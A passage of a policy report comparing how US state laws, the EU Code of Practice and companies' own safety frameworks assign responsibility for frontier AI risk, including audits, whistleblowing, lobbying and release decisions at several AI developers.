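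| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds little on who does what inside a company, but it gives the state more information about the company. A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write further rules on reporting and publication. Large frontier developers must file a statement that lists their significant owners and three contacts. A company that wants to report internal-use risk less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only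 has to inform the state.

New York and Illinois both require companies to have contacts who answer questions from officials. These contacts need no authority over safety, so a junior lawyer could fill the role. Neither law requires a company to name an officer responsible for catastrophic risk.

Illinois's audit comes closest to filling that gap. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, both the framework duty and the audit duty begin in 2028. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Few firms have that experience today. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party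 Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise.

The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, which includes the duty to follow its own framework. The report must describe and explain material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how the company designates and empowers the senior personnel responsible for implementation. That wording closely follows SB 1047, but Illinois left out SB 1047's explicit duty to appoint such personnel. A company that had not appointed anyone would probably receive an embarrassing audit report, but it is less clear that it would have broken the law.

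The company must give the auditor access to all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including the unredacted framework. It may require auditors to read them on its premises without taking notes. In the virus example, an auditor could compare the framework's approval rules with the launch records and find that nobody had sought the chief risk officer's approval. The auditor would not have to judge whether the approval rule was strict enough or repeat the virus test.

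Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Even if these authorities request the report, the law entitles them only to a redacted version, so their right of access is weaker than the one California's attorney general would have had under SB 1047.

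Illinois also copied California's whistleblower rules, including the anonymous channel and the quarterly report to directors, but left out the provisions on burden of proof and attorney's fees. Its act creates no right for individuals to sue, and its list of penalties does not include retaliation. An employee who suffers retaliation would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

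### One company under four texts

A hypothetical company has $10 billion in annual revenue. Its head of research both decides which models to build and approves their risk assessments. Its board has no risk committee and discusses safety once a year.

The company would fall short of the separation of roles that the UK's 2023 paper suggests, but this would not be a breach. It could reasonably claim to have kept the Seoul commitments if it regularly reviews the arrangement and funds the work.

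The EU Code is the first of the four texts that the company would have difficulty meeting. The company's structure does not match the Code's presumed arrangement for either monitoring or oversight, so if it has signed the Code, it would have to defend that structure to the AI Office. That would be hard to do, because the head of research approves his or her own department's assessments and the board looks at safety once a year.

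Under SB 53, whether a company's internal governance complies depends on what the company has published. Suppose a company states in its framework that the head of research approves risk assessments and the board reviews safety annually. If it does both, it complies, at least on this point. If it had instead promised approval by an officer independent of research, the same conduct would be a violation, and a public statement that it follows its framework could be another. A company that promises more therefore faces more legal risk than one that manages risk the same way but promises less.

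For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so California would have to win the maximum penalty for 300 separate violations to reach the same sum.

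## Why have companies preferred voluntary arrangements, and what have they put in place?

Companies asked for much of the freedom that the EU Code and SB 53 leave them. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent Germany's economy ministry its objections to the second draft of the Code in February 2025 and to the third in April. The German parliament's lobbying register lists both papers under *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). Trade groups in California made similar objections to SB 53 that summer.

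### Immature science and fixed rules

In the April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft argued that the Code should encourage outside assessment of models instead of requiring it. It called the science of evaluation "nascent" and wrote that few outsiders were qualified to test for systemic risk. It added that criteria for a valid outside test were still being developed. Microsoft wanted the Code to encourage an outside assessment before release only if the model posed risks beyond those of existing models and the company lacked the expertise to assess them but could find a qualified assessor.

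The shortage of assessors was real, but Microsoft's second condition would exempt any company with a good in-house team, even if that team was close to the people who wanted the launch. The argument also has little bearing on how to organise a company. Board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors have a long history in banking, nuclear power and aviation, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Microsoft did not object to them in either of its two papers.

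Microsoft's February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, mainly criticized the draft's rigidity. Under the draft, companies would commit a fixed percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment, which Microsoft thought would lock in current methods and discourage automated ones. Companies would also report every six months on whether they were following their safety frameworks and whether the frameworks were adequate. Microsoft predicted that these reports would take engineers away from safety work to write redundant documents. It preferred "outcome-oriented" measures, under which the regulator sets the result and the company chooses the method.

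The final Code partly does this by having companies assess their frameworks every 12 months and letting them depart from the presumed management structure if they can defend their own. But a rule about outcomes works only if someone has defined the outcome. Stelling and colleagues examined the safety frameworks of twelve companies, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many of their thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so a regulator that stopped prescribing methods would have little left to check.

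Industry groups complained about paperwork. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft of the Code an "insufficient" step in the right direction, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the legal certainty of the final text but found its testing duties vague and its bureaucracy excessive. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused large technology companies of lobbying to weaken the Code and said these companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

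### Secrets, penalties and whistleblowers

Microsoft also warned that the Code would expose trade secrets, such as how a model's architecture departs from standard designs. In a joint letter on California's SB 53, the state's Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet feared that criminals or foreign adversaries could get hold of even the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that companies send to the state. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed the letter in its analysis.

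SB 53 lets a company remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, provided it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the original for five years. This provision does not protect the summaries once the state holds them, so the objection is still partly valid. The objection is much weaker for governance information, because knowing which committee reviews a release would be of little use to a thief. Microsoft itself scored 90% for publicly describing its governance, the highest of the twelve companies.

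The trade groups called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also saw no need for special whistleblower rules, since existing law already protects employees who report illegal conduct, and they considered illegality a clear standard. They thought "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a test for research, where colleagues may disagree about what is risky. But protecting only reports of illegal conduct leaves out a tester who reports that their company is doing something dangerous but legal, the gap Governor Newsom's experts had identified.

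Those experts agreed with the trade groups on one point. SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, and the letter pointed out that a small company can build a dangerous model too. This is an argument for a wider law rather than voluntary arrangements.

The legislature wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or well enough to protect the public.

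### Who signed, who refused and who wanted a law

Anthropic agreed with the legislature and supported the bill. Its letter to the committee said the duties would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. It argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This position suited Anthropic, because the law would require little new work from it and would bind its rivals to the same rules. But the incentive it described is real, and a voluntary promise doesn't remove it.

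Anthropic was the only frontier AI company among the bill's registered supporters. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and three other business groups opposed the bill, while the groups that wrote the joint letter and one other group opposed it unless amended. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft are not listed under any of these positions. Some groups may not have had time to update their positions after late amendments narrowed the bill.

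The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Signing has no effect on internal governance at many of these companies, because the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few that provide the most advanced models.

xAI signed only that chapter. It accepted that part of the Code promotes safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It therefore took on the commitment about who answers for risk while rejecting the chapters on transparency and copyright. Google signed in full but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences.

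Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. These rewards make the code less voluntary than the Seoul commitments, which offered companies only a better reputation. Of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments, nine have signed at least the code's safety chapter.

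### The push for one federal standard

Even Anthropic would have preferred a national law. It told the committee that frontier AI safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations", but that AI would advance before Washington reached consensus. Without a national law, a company operating across the United States must track different deadlines, penalties and audit rules in each state. The extra cost for frameworks is modest so far because New York and Illinois copied California's list, but it would grow if other states wrote their own.

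Some members of Congress want to override the state laws. Republicans revived the idea in November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the draft would have subjected OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to audits twice a year, which is more than any state requires. House Democrats rejected it within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports, and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

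By September the Senate had become the more likely route. John Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms that Reuters had obtained. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

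By mid-September the negotiators had not published the bill's text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected the bill to be difficult to pass, though it remained the most likely way to get legislation that year.

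A power to block releases would go further than anything in SB 53. But a duty of care in product design does not specify who inside the company must see a bad test result or who may object. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their governance provisions, employees would lose SB 53's reporting channel, and Illinois's audits might never start.

### What the companies have written down

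The broadest evidence on companies' own arrangements comes from Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI, who assessed twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted most of the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored 0% on a criterion its framework did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. Vague wording such as "may consider" scored lower than a firm promise.

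Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. On governance alone, scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, with Google DeepMind at 12%, Meta at 15% and xAI at 16%.

| Governance arrangement | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed with a model | Six companies at 75% | xAI and Cohere at 10% |
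| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver at 90% | Nine companies at 10% or below |
| Separate risk executive | Anthropic at 75% | Eight companies at 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft at 50% | Seven companies at 0%, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon |
| External audit | G42 at 90%, Anthropic at 75% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among those at 10% or below |

Companies are thus much better at writing down how they will make decisions than at arranging for someone to check those decisions. A company could score 75% on governance just by copying the best provision from each of its peers, while the median score is 20%. For risk analysis, where the science is immature, the same approach would score only 39%. The researchers suggest that the gap in governance may exist because companies have not adopted mature practices, which weakens the case for waiting.

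These scores measure what the frameworks say, not how companies behave. Meta and Amazon are large listed companies that very probably have internal auditors, so a zero means only that the framework states no role for those auditors in AI risk. A company could also score well and ignore its framework. The benchmark is demanding by design and draws on earlier work by some of the same researchers. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. Other scorers rank companies differently. The website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead.

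### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Naver

Under the frameworks in force in 2025, the virus result from earlier sections would have gone to quite different people depending on the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the safety policy, would have decided on the release. They would have shared the decision with the board and, before the launch, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Other teams could inform the decision only "in some circumstances". A tester who thought the company was breaking its policy could report this anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or have the report passed to directors if it concerned that officer's conduct.

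That officer both approved deployments, which is part of running the business, and oversaw the policy, which is part of checking the business. The EU Code's presumed arrangement separates these roles, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell which one the post was meant to have. Anthropic also promised an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that the officer had followed the required procedure without assessing whether the virus safeguards worked.

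OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would have reviewed the result and the planned safeguards and made a recommendation to the company's leadership. Leadership would have made the decision, and could have done so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee could review the decision and demand reports, and the board could reverse it, a stronger power than Anthropic's framework gave its board. But the committee would have had to learn of the problem in time, and OpenAI's whistleblower policy, as its framework described it, did not promise to protect the tester from retaliation.

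At Naver, the South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee would have made the final decision, formally the strongest role given to directors among the three. But Naver scored only 10% for reporting risks to senior management and the board, so its framework did not ensure that directors would know what the testers had found.

Amazon's framework gave the board no such role. Results above a danger threshold went instead to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president for the model development team, who is likely to be the one who wants to launch.

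Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so its scores are for an earlier version. It had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues found this framework less comprehensive than the voluntary policy, which fits the incentive SB 53 creates to promise less in a document the state can enforce.

### Promises kept and broken since Seoul

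The twelve companies in the study had at least published a framework, as they promised in Seoul. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had not, and nobody could penalise them for it. Mistral has since taken on a firmer duty by signing the EU Code, which would oblige it to give the AI Office a framework for any model with systemic risk.

xAI published a framework and then departed from it. It had committed to sharing evaluation results, yet it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A draft of its framework from February 2025 contained specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, no longer had those thresholds. It also replaced many promises of what xAI "would" do with things it "may" do, and dropped a commitment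 to have outsiders test its safeguards.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They caution that weaker public wording does not necessarily mean weaker practice inside the company. Still, the Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach only if they explain the change publicly, and xAI's revision did not meet this condition.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and published its reasons at length. This satisfied the Seoul requirement of openness, so Anthropic withdrew its most important promise without breaking any rule.

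Later that year Anthropic released its model Mythos 5.1 without first giving the UK's AI Security Institute access. A few days afterwards its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but objects to relying on a company's good faith in place of a regulator.
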